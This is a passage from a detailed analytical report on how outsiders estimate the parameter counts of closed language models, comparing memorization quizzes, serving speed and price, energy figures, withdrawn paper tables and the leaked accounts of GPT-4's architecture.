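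Each model ends up with 444 accuracy figures. Nikolić reduces these to a single number, *z*, with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of figures that varies most from model to model. The calculation does not use the models' sizes. Nikolić then fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

N = 41.18 e^(0.62 z)

The curve accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of model size. Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn and estimated its size from the others, and every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Half the estimated size therefore serves as a lower bound.

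A second test compares two models directly by averaging the difference in their accuracy on each text. If neither model is better overall, either is equally likely to do better on any given text, so the program flips the signs of these averages in many combinations and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. The test treats all the fragments from a text as a group because one developer may have had more copies of that text. About 90 per cent of its results for the dense models were right, and it detected a similar share of the true differences. If a closed model beats a dense model of known size, that size becomes another lower bound on the closed model's size. Nikolić reports the higher bound.

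The assumption that all the models had similar exposure to the texts is hard to check. Nikolić ranked the 37 texts by each model's accuracy and found that the rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. The models therefore tend to do well on the same texts, but that could be partly because some texts are more predictable than others. The correlation does not show that every developer used the same number of copies of each text.

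### Lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models

Nikolić calibrated the method only on dense models, arguing that a mixture-of-experts model cannot remember more than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. If so, the dense curve gives a lower bound on a mixture-of-experts model's size. Nikolić tested this on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reported that every bound was below the true size, most of them far below. The bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was 111 billion parameters, 11 per cent of its listed size of 1 trillion, and the bound for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 60 per cent of its true size.

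The tightest bound appears to be wrong. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, and gives it a lower bound of 151 billion. But the model is a further-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters because its experts share the rest of each layer. The bound is therefore about 7 per cent too high. This error matters little in practice, but it means the bounds held for 15 of the 16 models.

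Li's results also cast some doubt on Nikolić's argument. Mixture-of-experts models scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher on the quiz than the trend line for dense models predicts for their total size. Better training data could explain the difference, but it still means that a method calibrated on dense models can estimate more parameters than a model has in total.

### The two methods compared

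Nikolić tested 21 closed models. The table compares the results for nine of them with the sizes implied by Li's revised line, in billions of parameters. Some figures in the last column come from applying that line to Li's published scores. None of the models used a separate reasoning stage.

| Model | Nikolić: lower bound | Nikolić: dense-equivalent estimate | Li: score (%) | Li: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
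| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 17 | 62.2 | 250 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 77.2 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 21 | 67.1 | 500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 72.3 | 1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | 572 | 51.1 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 | 70.0 | 760 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 73.5 | 1,300 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 | 47.1 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 | 144 | 62.1 | 240 |

The two methods give similar estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 18 times Nikolić's, while his estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is less than a tenth of Nikolić's. A simple rescaling of either method's estimates could not remove both differences.

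A lower bound of 111 billion parameters is consistent with an estimate of 2.2 trillion. The methods conflict only if one treats Nikolić's dense-equivalent figure as the model's actual size, which Nikolić avoids doing for closed models. Nikolić nevertheless reads the results as a sign that OpenAI has kept its models under a strict parameter ceiling, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion. The matching bounds are weak evidence for a ceiling, because all three come from the direct comparison, which can only return the size of one of the dense reference models, and one of those models, Cohere's Command A, has 111 billion parameters.

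If GPT-4.1 is a mixture of experts, its total size could be well above 122 billion parameters. Among the 16 open models, the dense-equivalent estimate was as little as a fifth of the listed total. The same ratio would put GPT-4.1 at about 620 billion parameters, still just below Li's interval of 677 billion to 6.9 trillion.

Li's estimate could also be too high. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters, scored so well on the quiz that Li's method estimated its size at 1.5 trillion, more than five times the true figure. If the method overestimated GPT-4.1 by a similar factor, that model would have about 410 billion parameters instead of 2.2 trillion. Both results are therefore compatible with a model of roughly 400 to 600 billion parameters, but only if Li's method overestimated, and the other method underestimated, by close to the most that each did on open models.

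Finlayson and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo's width to estimate that it has 7 billion active parameters. That is much closer to Nikolić's 17 billion than to Li's 250 billion, but it does not rule out Li's figure, because the total number of parameters could be much larger than the active number.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the questions in tier 5, compared with 15 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The revised line gives an estimate of 1.1 trillion parameters for the older model and 49 billion for the newer one. Anthropic is unlikely to have made the model more than twenty times smaller, and Li attributes most of the difference in score to refusals. Refusals also lower the estimate for Claude Opus, from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

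If wrong answers are not penalized, guessing raises a model's estimated size, because some guesses are right. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer a question correctly in the hardest tiers, it almost always gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. Without a penalty, its estimated parameter count is four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, which often refuses. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer and the floor in place, the estimate for both models is 1.2 trillion.

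Nikolić's prompts require only a one-word answer, which leaves less room for refusal, but chat training can still suppress recitation, as it apparently did in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If OpenAI trains its models more strongly against reciting text, Nikolić's method will underestimate their size. This would help explain the low figures for OpenAI, but nobody has tested it.

Many models can reason, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning and found that it raised scores by 2.3 percentage points on average, enough to increase a parameter estimate by about 40 per cent. The effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. The largest gain was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Its estimate was 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it, although its weights were the same.

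Nikolić tests models only with reasoning switched off, because a model that reasons could work out a missing word from context. This excludes OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models, whose reasoning users cannot switch off. Reasoning cannot explain the gap for GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning stage. For Claude Opus 4.6, it raises Li's estimate only from 1.3 to 1.6 trillion parameters.

**Extrapolation.** Both methods estimate the largest closed models from smaller open ones. Nikolić's largest dense reference models have 405 billion parameters, so a direct comparison can't give a bound above that, and the estimate of 866 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 lies on a part of the curve beyond any dense reference model of known size. Li's line is based on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, but very few have more than 1 trillion. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, about three times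 the size of the largest of these models. Fitting the line only to mixture-of-experts models raises the estimate to 5.5 trillion, and no open model is large enough to test which line is more accurate.

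## Estimating size from prices, speed and slips in published papers

Li and Nikolić estimated a model's size from what it has memorized. An older approach uses the cost of running the model, because a larger model needs more hardware to generate text at the same speed. Parameter counts for closed models have also appeared in papers by employees of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and some readers took these figures for leaks.

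### How memory speed limits size

To generate a token, the chips that run a model must read its active parameters from memory. Modern AI chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers, so reading usually limits speed. Providers therefore handle many requests in a batch, so that the chips can read the parameters once and use them to calculate the next token for every request. The chips must also read the attention vectors stored for each conversation, which the requests do not share.

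The speed that each user sees is therefore roughly

tokens per second = (u × n × M) / (b × P + r × k)

where *n* is the number of chips, *M* is the rate at which one chip can read its memory, *u* is the share of that rate achieved in practice, *P* is the number of parameters read per step, *b* is the number of bytes per parameter, *r* is the number of requests in the batch and *k* is the size of one request's attention vectors.

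Suppose a provider serves a model at 100 tokens per second on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip can read 4.8 terabytes per second from memory. If the software achieves half of that, the eight chips together read 19.2 terabytes per second, or 192 gigabytes in the hundredth of a second available for each token. If 32 requests share the chips and each has one gigabyte of attention vectors, 160 gigabytes remain for the weights. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, that is 160 billion parameters. The model's calculations would use only about 6 per cent of the chips' computing capacity.

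The cost of running the model depends on the number of chips. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) uses a rate of $3 per chip per hour. At that rate, the eight chips cost $24 an hour. They produce 3,200 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost about $2.08. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the observed speed stays the same.

| Assumption | Parameters read per step (billions) | Cost per million output tokens |
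|---|---|---|
| Original example | 160 | $2.08 |
| 16 bits per parameter | 80 | $2.08 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 320 | $2.08 |
| Two tokens from each reading of the weights | 352 | $2.08 |
| 32 chips | 736 | $8.33 |

An outsider sees only the speed and the price. If the provider charges $10 per million tokens, every row of the table is possible, and the sizes they imply differ by a factor of nine. The last row is somewhat optimistic, because chips lose time exchanging data and 32 would probably run less efficiently than eight. But an analyst can use the price to rule it out only by assuming that the provider makes a large profit on each token.

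The row with two tokens per reading represents a common shortcut. Some providers have a small program guess the next few tokens, and the main model then checks them all at once. Cursor added the extra layers in Composer 2 for this purpose.

### Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used this kind of reasoning in December 2024 to argue that the leading models had become about ten times smaller than GPT-4. The argument started from OpenAI's own products:

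| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | At most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100–150 | $10 |

GPT-4o was much faster and cheaper than its predecessors, so it was probably much smaller. To estimate its size, Erdil used an internal Epoch model of how fast and how cheaply H200 chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. After allowing for a profit margin, Erdil found that a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched OpenAI's speed and price. This put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, though Erdil warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

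The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation takes GPT-4's size as given. The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from a leak that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2023, and OpenAI has never confirmed it. The calculation also assumes that GPT-4o has the same ratio of total to active parameters as GPT-4. If OpenAI changed that ratio, GPT-4o could have many more parameters than Erdil estimated and still run at the same speed.

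The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. The model produced about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million tokens. Erdil found that a very well optimised provider might serve even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. The case for a smaller model therefore depended on Erdil's assumption that Anthropic charged well above cost. The speed also held up with prompts as long as 100,000 tokens. Erdil called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess.

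Open models provided some supporting evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, did better than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. This shows that a company could have matched GPT-4 with a far smaller model, though not that OpenAI did so. Companies also had a financial reason to use smaller models once ChatGPT had greatly increased demand for AI products. Training a smaller model on more text, or training it to imitate a larger one, would make every later query cheaper.

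Nikolić's later recall test gives GPT-4o a lower bound of 111 billion parameters and a dense-equivalent estimate of 139 billion. Both are consistent with Erdil's 200 billion. Li's original quiz implied 720 billion, but Li later abandoned the scoring method that produced that figure.

Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, and gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the next generation, which would include GPT-5, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the parameter counts that would settle this. Prices are not much help either. In March 2026 OpenAI charged $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, 50 per cent more than for GPT-4o in late 2024, but its chips, software and profit margins may all have changed since then. Anyone repeating Erdil's calculation for a current model has to estimate all three again.

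### What speed and price leave out

Nikolić objects that such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about a provider's hardware and pricing. For example, a company that quantizes its weights to 4 bits instead of 8 can serve a model twice as large at the same speed, and customers have no direct way to find out which precision it uses.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to size this way. For a single request, the chips read only the experts chosen for one token, but in a batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips read many more. For example, each expert layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts to choose from and uses 8 of them per token. If the choices were random, a batch of 32 tokens would need about 64 per cent of the experts. The 160 billion parameters in the worked example are therefore a ceiling on the active count, which could be far lower, and the total could be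 higher.

The whole model has to fit in memory, but this is a loose limit on its size. Eight H200 chips hold about 1.1 trillion bytes, and outsiders don't know how many chips the model runs on.

A model's total and active parameter counts are easy to confuse, even when the company publishes both. Willison (2026) at first misread Microsoft's announcement of two new models and reported their active parameters as their total size. MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, and MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion, of which 5 billion are active. Each total is more than 27 times the active count, so someone who inferred the active count perfectly from speed would still know very little about the total.

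### A check against ChatGPT's energy use

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4o's size. In February 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated that a typical GPT-4o query took about 0.3 watt-hours. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, a figure that seemed relevant to GPT-4o's size.

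Epoch assumed that GPT-4o had 100 billion active parameters and produced 500 tokens per reply. At two operations per parameter per token, a reply takes 10¹⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, but Epoch assumed that it achieved only a tenth of this, so the reply would occupy one chip for about a second. Including a share of the power for the server and the building, the chip would draw about 1,050 watts, so the reply would use about 0.29 watt-hours.

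The match with Altman's figure is good evidence that Epoch had the energy roughly right, and that the widely quoted older estimate of 3 watt-hours was too high. It says much less about the model. In Epoch's calculation,

energy ∝ (active parameters × tokens per reply) / share of the chip's speed achieved

so a model with 50 billion active parameters would use the same energy if it wrote replies twice as long, or if its chips ran half as efficiently. Epoch chose several of its assumptions to be pessimistic, and errors in them could cancel out.

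Altman also didn't explain what he had counted, such as whether his average included cooling or idle machines. It presumably covered every model that ChatGPT used, including small ones, and queries of every length. Epoch's calculation uses active parameters, so even a perfect match could not have confirmed the total of 200 billion.

### CodeFusion and the figure of 20 billion

In October 2023, Singh, Cambronero and colleagues presented *CodeFusion*, a small Microsoft model that writes computer code. They compared it with larger systems in a table that listed GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. They cited no source for the number.

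Many readers assumed that Microsoft's researchers knew the true figure. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* called it a "leak", in quotation marks, and inferred that OpenAI had greatly compressed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The figure was believable because GPT-3.5 Turbo was fast and cost one-fifteenth as much as GPT-4.

The researchers soon withdrew the paper. In a comment on its preprint page, they called the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and said they had taken it from an article without citing it and had no direct knowledge of the model's size. SomeOddCodeGuy quotes the comment in *Clearing up confusion*, a post on a developers' site. The article, published by Forbes that February, said that ChatGPT had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It gave no source for this and appeared before OpenAI released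 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The comment alone does not prove where the number came from, because a company that had accidentally revealed a secret might also want to disown it. But the Forbes article had given the same number for the same product eight months earlier, which makes the researchers' explanation easy to believe. The paper therefore adds no evidence for the figure beyond the article itself. The figure could still be right if Forbes had a good source or guessed correctly.

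### MEDEC and its list of model sizes

A longer list appeared about a year later. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well language models and doctors find errors in clinical notes. The team came from Microsoft's health division and the University of Washington. In describing the models, they gave approximate parameter counts:

| Model | Parameters in *MEDEC* (billions) |
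|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 |
| ChatGPT | 175 |
| GPT-4 | 1,760 |
| GPT-4o | 200 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 |
| o1-mini | 100 |
| o1-preview | 300 |

The version dated 3 January 2025 says that the researchers took these estimates from public articles, "cannot vouch for their accuracy" and included them only to put the models' performance in context. A footnote lists the articles, mostly from blogs and small websites, but does not show which estimate came from which article.

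Nobody seems to have checked the list against inside information. It puts ChatGPT at 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3 and almost nine times the figure in *CodeFusion*, although Microsoft employees worked on both papers. It also gives GPT-4o mini the version name of the full GPT-4o. And Microsoft had no obvious way of knowing the size of Anthropic's model, which Erdil guessed to be more than twice the list's figure.

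Erdil's article and *MEDEC* appeared within weeks of each other and both give GPT-4o 200 billion parameters, but the two estimates may not be independent. *MEDEC*'s footnote does not mention Erdil's article, but some of the websites it lists may have based their figures on the same prices and speeds, or repeated someone who had.

Later sources repeated the numbers without the disclaimer. In April 2025, Kellogg, in *Bluesky Thread*, described the list as "previously unknown model sizes" from a Microsoft paper and left out the "approximately" sign from every entry except Claude's. That November, *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), another study of medical errors, gave the same sizes for GPT-4o mini and o1-mini. By then, Ben Abacha and colleagues had dropped the estimates from the peer-reviewed version of their paper. If several sources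 now give GPT-4o mini 8 billion parameters, they are probably repeating the same guess.

### How large was GPT-3.5 Turbo?

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the closed model with the most varied evidence about its size. Finlayson and colleagues calculated from its output probabilities that its width was at most about 4,650, and guessed 4,096. Nikolić estimated from a test of recall that it has at least 9 billion parameters. *CodeFusion* gives its size as 20 billion parameters.

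Whether these are consistent depends on the architecture. The table uses the usual estimate of parameter count, 12 × layers × width², plus the token embeddings and output matrix for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In the hypothetical mixture-of-experts model, each layer has four feed-forward blocks of ordinary size and sends each token through one.

| Possible design | Width | Active parameters (billions) | Total parameters (billions) | At least 9 billion in total? |
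|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 layers | 4,096 | 7.3 | 7.3 | No |
| Dense, 32 layers | 4,608 | 9.1 | 9.1 | Yes |
| Dense, 95 layers | 4,096 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Mixture of four experts, 32 layers | 4,096 | 7.3 | 20 | Yes |
| GPT-3's published design, 96 layers | 12,288 | 175 | 175 | Yes |

The most conventional reading of the width, a dense model of about 7 billion parameters, conflicts with Nikolić's bound. The conflict is mild because the bound comes partly from a comparison test that is wrong about one time in ten. There is no conflict if the width was 4,608, which is within the range Finlayson and colleagues measured.

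A dense model with 20 billion parameters is possible but would be odd. At a width of 4,096 it would need about 95 layers, three times as many as Llama 2 7B. OpenAI could have used fewer layers with unusually large feed-forward blocks, as Google did in Gemma 2 27B. A mixture of experts fits all three numbers more easily, because it can have about 7 billion active parameters and 20 billion in total. But the number of experts in the table was free to vary, and with about 40 experts instead of four, the same design would reach 175 billion. The measured width therefore rules out GPT-3's original architecture for this model, but not a total of 175 billion parameters, or even the 250 billion that Li's quiz implies.

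Nikolić's dense-equivalent estimate of 17 billion parameters is close to 20 billion, but estimates for open dense models were off by up to a factor of two. If the model is dense, it could therefore have anywhere from about 9 to 34 billion parameters. If it is a mixture of experts, the estimate could be much too low.

The three numbers may be for different models, since OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo several times under the same name. Finlayson and colleagues measured a version from January 2024, three months after *CodeFusion* appeared and almost a year after the Forbes article.

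## GPT-4's architecture: leaks and outside inference

Erdil's estimate of GPT-4o's size started from a figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI has never published. That figure became widely accepted in the summer of 2023, after a podcast interview and the leak of a paywalled article. Very little of the evidence cited since then is independent of those two accounts.

### Early rumours and George Hotz's claim

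Rumours about GPT-4's size began before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. A widely shared chart gave it 100 trillion parameters, a figure Sam Altman publicly dismissed that January. By June, a much lower figure was familiar enough for a host of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, to suggest "a trillion parameters" to a guest.

The guest was George Hotz, a programmer famous for unlocking the iPhone who later founded the self-driving company Comma.ai. Hotz replied that GPT-4 had 220 billion parameters "in each head" and was an eight-way mixture model. He described it as the same model trained eight times, with "some little trick". He also said it did 16 inferences, but did not explain what he meant. Hotz did not work at OpenAI and named no source. The hosts warned in their show notes that the discussion of GPT-4 was "mostly rumor".

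Hotz did not give a total. On 21 June, Weights & Biases' *AI Expert Speculates on GPT-4 Architecture* multiplied 8 by 220 billion to get 1.76 trillion parameters. *MEDEC* lists the same number for GPT-4, so its figure probably goes back to Hotz. The total is correct only if the eight parts share no parameters, unlike the experts in Mistral's Mixtral models, which share some.

Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the programming library PyTorch, wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it aloud, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). Hotz therefore probably didn't invent the numbers, but both men could have heard them from the same person.

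### The SemiAnalysis report and its leaked summary

The research firm SemiAnalysis published a more detailed account on 10 July 2023, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong said they had gathered information "from many sources", which they did not name. Only subscribers could read their figures for the architecture.

In the free introduction, Patel and Wong themselves inferred that GPT-4 does not use every parameter for every token. They calculated that memory speed would prevent a dense model with a trillion parameters from generating text fast enough for quick readers, even on eight H100 chips. But OpenAI managed reading speed on older A100 chips, with a model that Patel and Wong put at over a trillion parameters. Their argument depends on that size, because a dense model with a couple of hundred billion parameters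 could also have been fast enough. The speed alone therefore does not show that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts.

The paid section soon leaked. *GPT-4*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, traces the leak to a tweet of 11 July that its author later deleted, and The Decoder reported that the details spread through Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. An anonymous copy of the summary, *GPT-4 Tokens*, shows that its author was much surer of some claims than of others:

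| Claim in the leaked summary | How the summary presents it |
|---|---|
| About 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers | "We believe" |
| 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters, two used per token | As fact |
| About 55 billion shared parameters for attention | As fact |
| About 13 trillion training tokens, counting repeats | As fact |
| 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days | As fact |
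| A simple method of choosing experts | "Allegedly" |
| Training cost of $63 million | Calculated from an assumed price of $1 per chip-hour |
| A small model that drafts tokens for the large one to check | "Not sure 100%" |
| Training data from pirate libraries and Sci-Hub | "Speculations" |
| A hand-collected set of college textbooks | "My own opinion" |

Some of these opinions probably belong to the person who wrote the summary rather than to Patel and Wong. Other details changed as people repeated the claims. LifeArchitect's page described the design as 15 experts of 120 billion parameters each, which also multiplies to 1.8 trillion, so a source can repeat the familiar total while getting the architecture wrong.

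At least one detail cannot be right as written. The summary attributes 5 trillion training tokens to RefinedWeb, a collection of web text that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. The writer may have meant a similar collection that OpenAI made.

### Do the figures fit together?

The leaked figures for the experts and the shared parameters give

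total parameters = 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion

active parameters = 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion

These match the summary's rounded figures of 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. With 13 trillion training tokens, the usual rule for training compute gives

C ≈ 6 × (277 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is within 1 per cent of the summary's 2.15 × 10²⁵.

The hardware figures lead to a similar result. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision normally used for training. At that speed, 25,000 of them would perform about 6.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days or 6.7 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. OpenAI would have needed 35 per cent of that maximum over 90 days or 32 per cent over 100 days, and the summary gives a range of 32 to 36 per cent. That is plausible for a large training run. Meta later reported 38 to 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and the summary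 attributes GPT-4's lower figure partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved versions.

The summary has small errors elsewhere. At $1 per chip-hour, running 25,000 chips for 100 days would cost $60 million, so a cost of $63 million implies 105 days. The summary also lists 560 trillion operations per token, but two operations for each of 280 billion parameters is only 560 billion.

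A less obvious problem is that the summary's figure for shared attention parameters seems too high for the kind of attention it describes. In a conventional layer of width *d*, the feed-forward block has about 8*d*² parameters and attention has about 4*d*². With 120 layers and a width of 10,752, for example, each expert would have 111.0 billion parameters and attention would have 55.5 billion, which almost exactly matches the summary. But the summary also says the model uses multi-query attention, which saves memory by storing one set of attention vectors instead of many and would need only about 28 billion parameters at that width. Either OpenAI chose unusual proportions or at least one of these details is wrong. The model's total would round to 1.8 trillion parameters with either attention figure, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

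### Why consistency is not proof

Most of these agreements would occur even if the figures were false. Anyone who has the size and number of the experts can calculate the total and active parameters. Multiplying the active parameters by the training tokens and by six gives the compute, and dividing that by the hardware's maximum gives the utilization. The summary's compute figure is so close to this product that someone probably calculated it instead of copying it from OpenAI's records.

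Comparing the token and hardware figures is a real test only if they came from separate sources. Even then, the test is easy to pass, because most engineers would accept any utilization between about 20 and 50 per cent as plausible. With 13 trillion tokens and the leaked hardware figures, that range allows anything from about 160 to 430 billion active parameters.

The hardware figure was also circulating before Patel and Wong published. In the June podcast, a host said that training GPT-4 had taken 100 "person-years", where a "person" is Hotz's unit for the computing power of 64 A100s. That comes to 6,400 A100s for a year, or about 2.3 million chip-days, which is within the range of 2.25 to 2.5 million that the leaked summary implies. The match suggests that the podcast and the article drew on some of the same information.

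### Where Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree

The two accounts have similar totals but describe different designs:

| Feature | Hotz | Leaked SemiAnalysis summary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | 8 | 16 |
| Size of each | 220 billion parameters | 111 billion, plus 55 billion shared |
| Design | The same model trained eight times | Separate feed-forward blocks with shared attention |
| Use of the experts | 16 unexplained "inferences" | Two experts per token |
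| Images | A vision model that feeds the same kind of tokens to the language model | A separate image encoder connected through extra attention layers |

Two experts of 111 billion parameters each total 222 billion, which is close to Hotz's 220 billion. Hotz may therefore have heard a distorted version of the design in the SemiAnalysis report, with each pair of experts counted as one and the 16 experts turned into 16 inferences. This is a guess, but if it is right, the two accounts have a common origin, and their agreement on the total does not independently confirm it.

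Weights & Biases interpreted the 16 inferences as 16 rounds in which GPT-4 revises its output. Hotz did not say this in the podcast, and the leaked summary describes nothing like it.

### The argument from inconsistent answers

In August 2023, a blogger argued from GPT-4's behaviour that the model was a mixture of experts, according to Best of AI's *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023). At a temperature of zero, the software should always choose the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same prompt. GPT-4's answers still varied, and substantially more than those of most other OpenAI models.

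A mixture of experts can cause this if each expert processes only a limited number of tokens from a batch. When a batch combines different customers' requests, tokens from one request can fill an expert, and tokens from another that would have gone there may go to a different expert or skip that step. The answer to one customer's prompt can therefore depend on what other customers send at the same moment.

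But dense models can also give inconsistent answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Contributors to OpenAI's developer forum offered this explanation in *A question on determinism*, and another forum thread, *Why the API output is inconsistent even after the temperature is set*, presents it alongside the one based on experts. Willison (2025) described work by the AI company Thinking Machines that traced most of the inconsistency to changes in batch size, which alter the order of calculations in dense models too. Li also mentions quantization and using a small model to draft tokens, which the leaked summary lists as a possibility for GPT-4.

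The blogger did not rely on the leak to make the measurements, but interpreted them starting from the rumour that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. GPT-4's greater inconsistency is weak evidence for that design, since different hardware or serving software could have the same effect. Researchers cannot infer the number or size of the experts from this inconsistency.

### Nvidia's "GPT-MoE-1.8T"

Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used, appeared to support the leaked total in March 2024. At the company's annual conference, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide with a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T". Many viewers assumed this was GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia and a former OpenAI intern, wrote "GPT-4-1.8T" in a post about the event. AIwire (2024) paraphrased Huang as saying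 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters.

Nvidia may well have known the true figure, because it works closely with its largest customers. But the number had been public for eight months, and an engineer looking for a realistic example could have used it. Neither the slide nor Fan's post gives a source.

Huang's figure for training compute looks like a rough illustration. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports it as 30 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 × 10²⁵, about 40 per cent more than in the leak. That would imply about 18 trillion training tokens if 280 billion parameters were active, but only 2.8 trillion if all 1.8 trillion were. AIwire's report mentions "several trillion tokens", which is closer to the lower figure, so Huang may have multiplied round numbers as if the model were dense.

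Nvidia's example of the necessary hardware is no more decisive. ETCentric's *GTC* quotes a figure of 8,000 Nvidia Hopper chips for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. If training lasted the 90 days that Fan mentioned for newer chips, utilization would be about 35 per cent using the leaked compute figure and about 49 per cent using Huang's, both of which are plausible.

### GPT-4's score on factual questions

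Li's quiz provides evidence that does not depend on the leak, because its calibration uses only open models. GPT-4 answered 68.6 per cent of the questions correctly in the revised version. The fitted line gives

N = 10^((0.686 − 0.242) / 0.159) ≈ 620 billion parameters

The 90 per cent prediction interval runs from about 190 billion to 2 trillion parameters. The leaked total of 1.8 trillion falls just inside it, but an open model of that size would be expected to score about 76 per cent, 7 points more than GPT-4 did.

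The interval also includes 280 billion, so this result doesn't rule out a dense model whose total size equals the leaked active parameter count. Such a model would need the same compute to train on the same number of tokens. Without the leaks, outsiders would have fairly good reason to think that GPT-4 had hundreds of billions of parameters, but not that it had well over a trillion.

### OpenAI's silence and the strength of each claim

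Apart from Altman's dismissal of the 100 trillion figure, OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed or denied any number for GPT-4's size as of October 2026. The Decoder found no statement from the company when the leaks appeared, and Windows Report noted in 2024 that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied them. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still had to use estimates of GPT-4's training compute and duration. OpenAI's silence is not evidence for the leak, because the company had already decided to withhold these details and correcting a wrong figure would reveal something about the right one.

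The claim that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts deserves the most confidence. Hotz, SemiAnalysis and Nvidia all described such a design, and it would let a very large model run at the speed customers observed. The estimate that training took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is also credible as an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* calls this figure likely, but the known evidence does not justify the precision of "2.15 × 10²⁵".

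The total of 1.8 trillion parameters is plausible and may be exactly right, but it is unconfirmed. The architectural details are less certain, because Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree about the number of experts, and the summary's figures for attention are hard to reconcile with the type of attention it describes. These claims concern the original GPT-4, and OpenAI could have changed the design in GPT-4 Turbo and later versions.

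The claims about particular training sources and about the 16 rounds of revision are the least reliable. The summary labels its remarks about pirate libraries and textbooks as speculation or opinion, and the claim about rounds of revision appears to come from other people's interpretation of one unexplained remark by Hotz.

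## Estimating training compute

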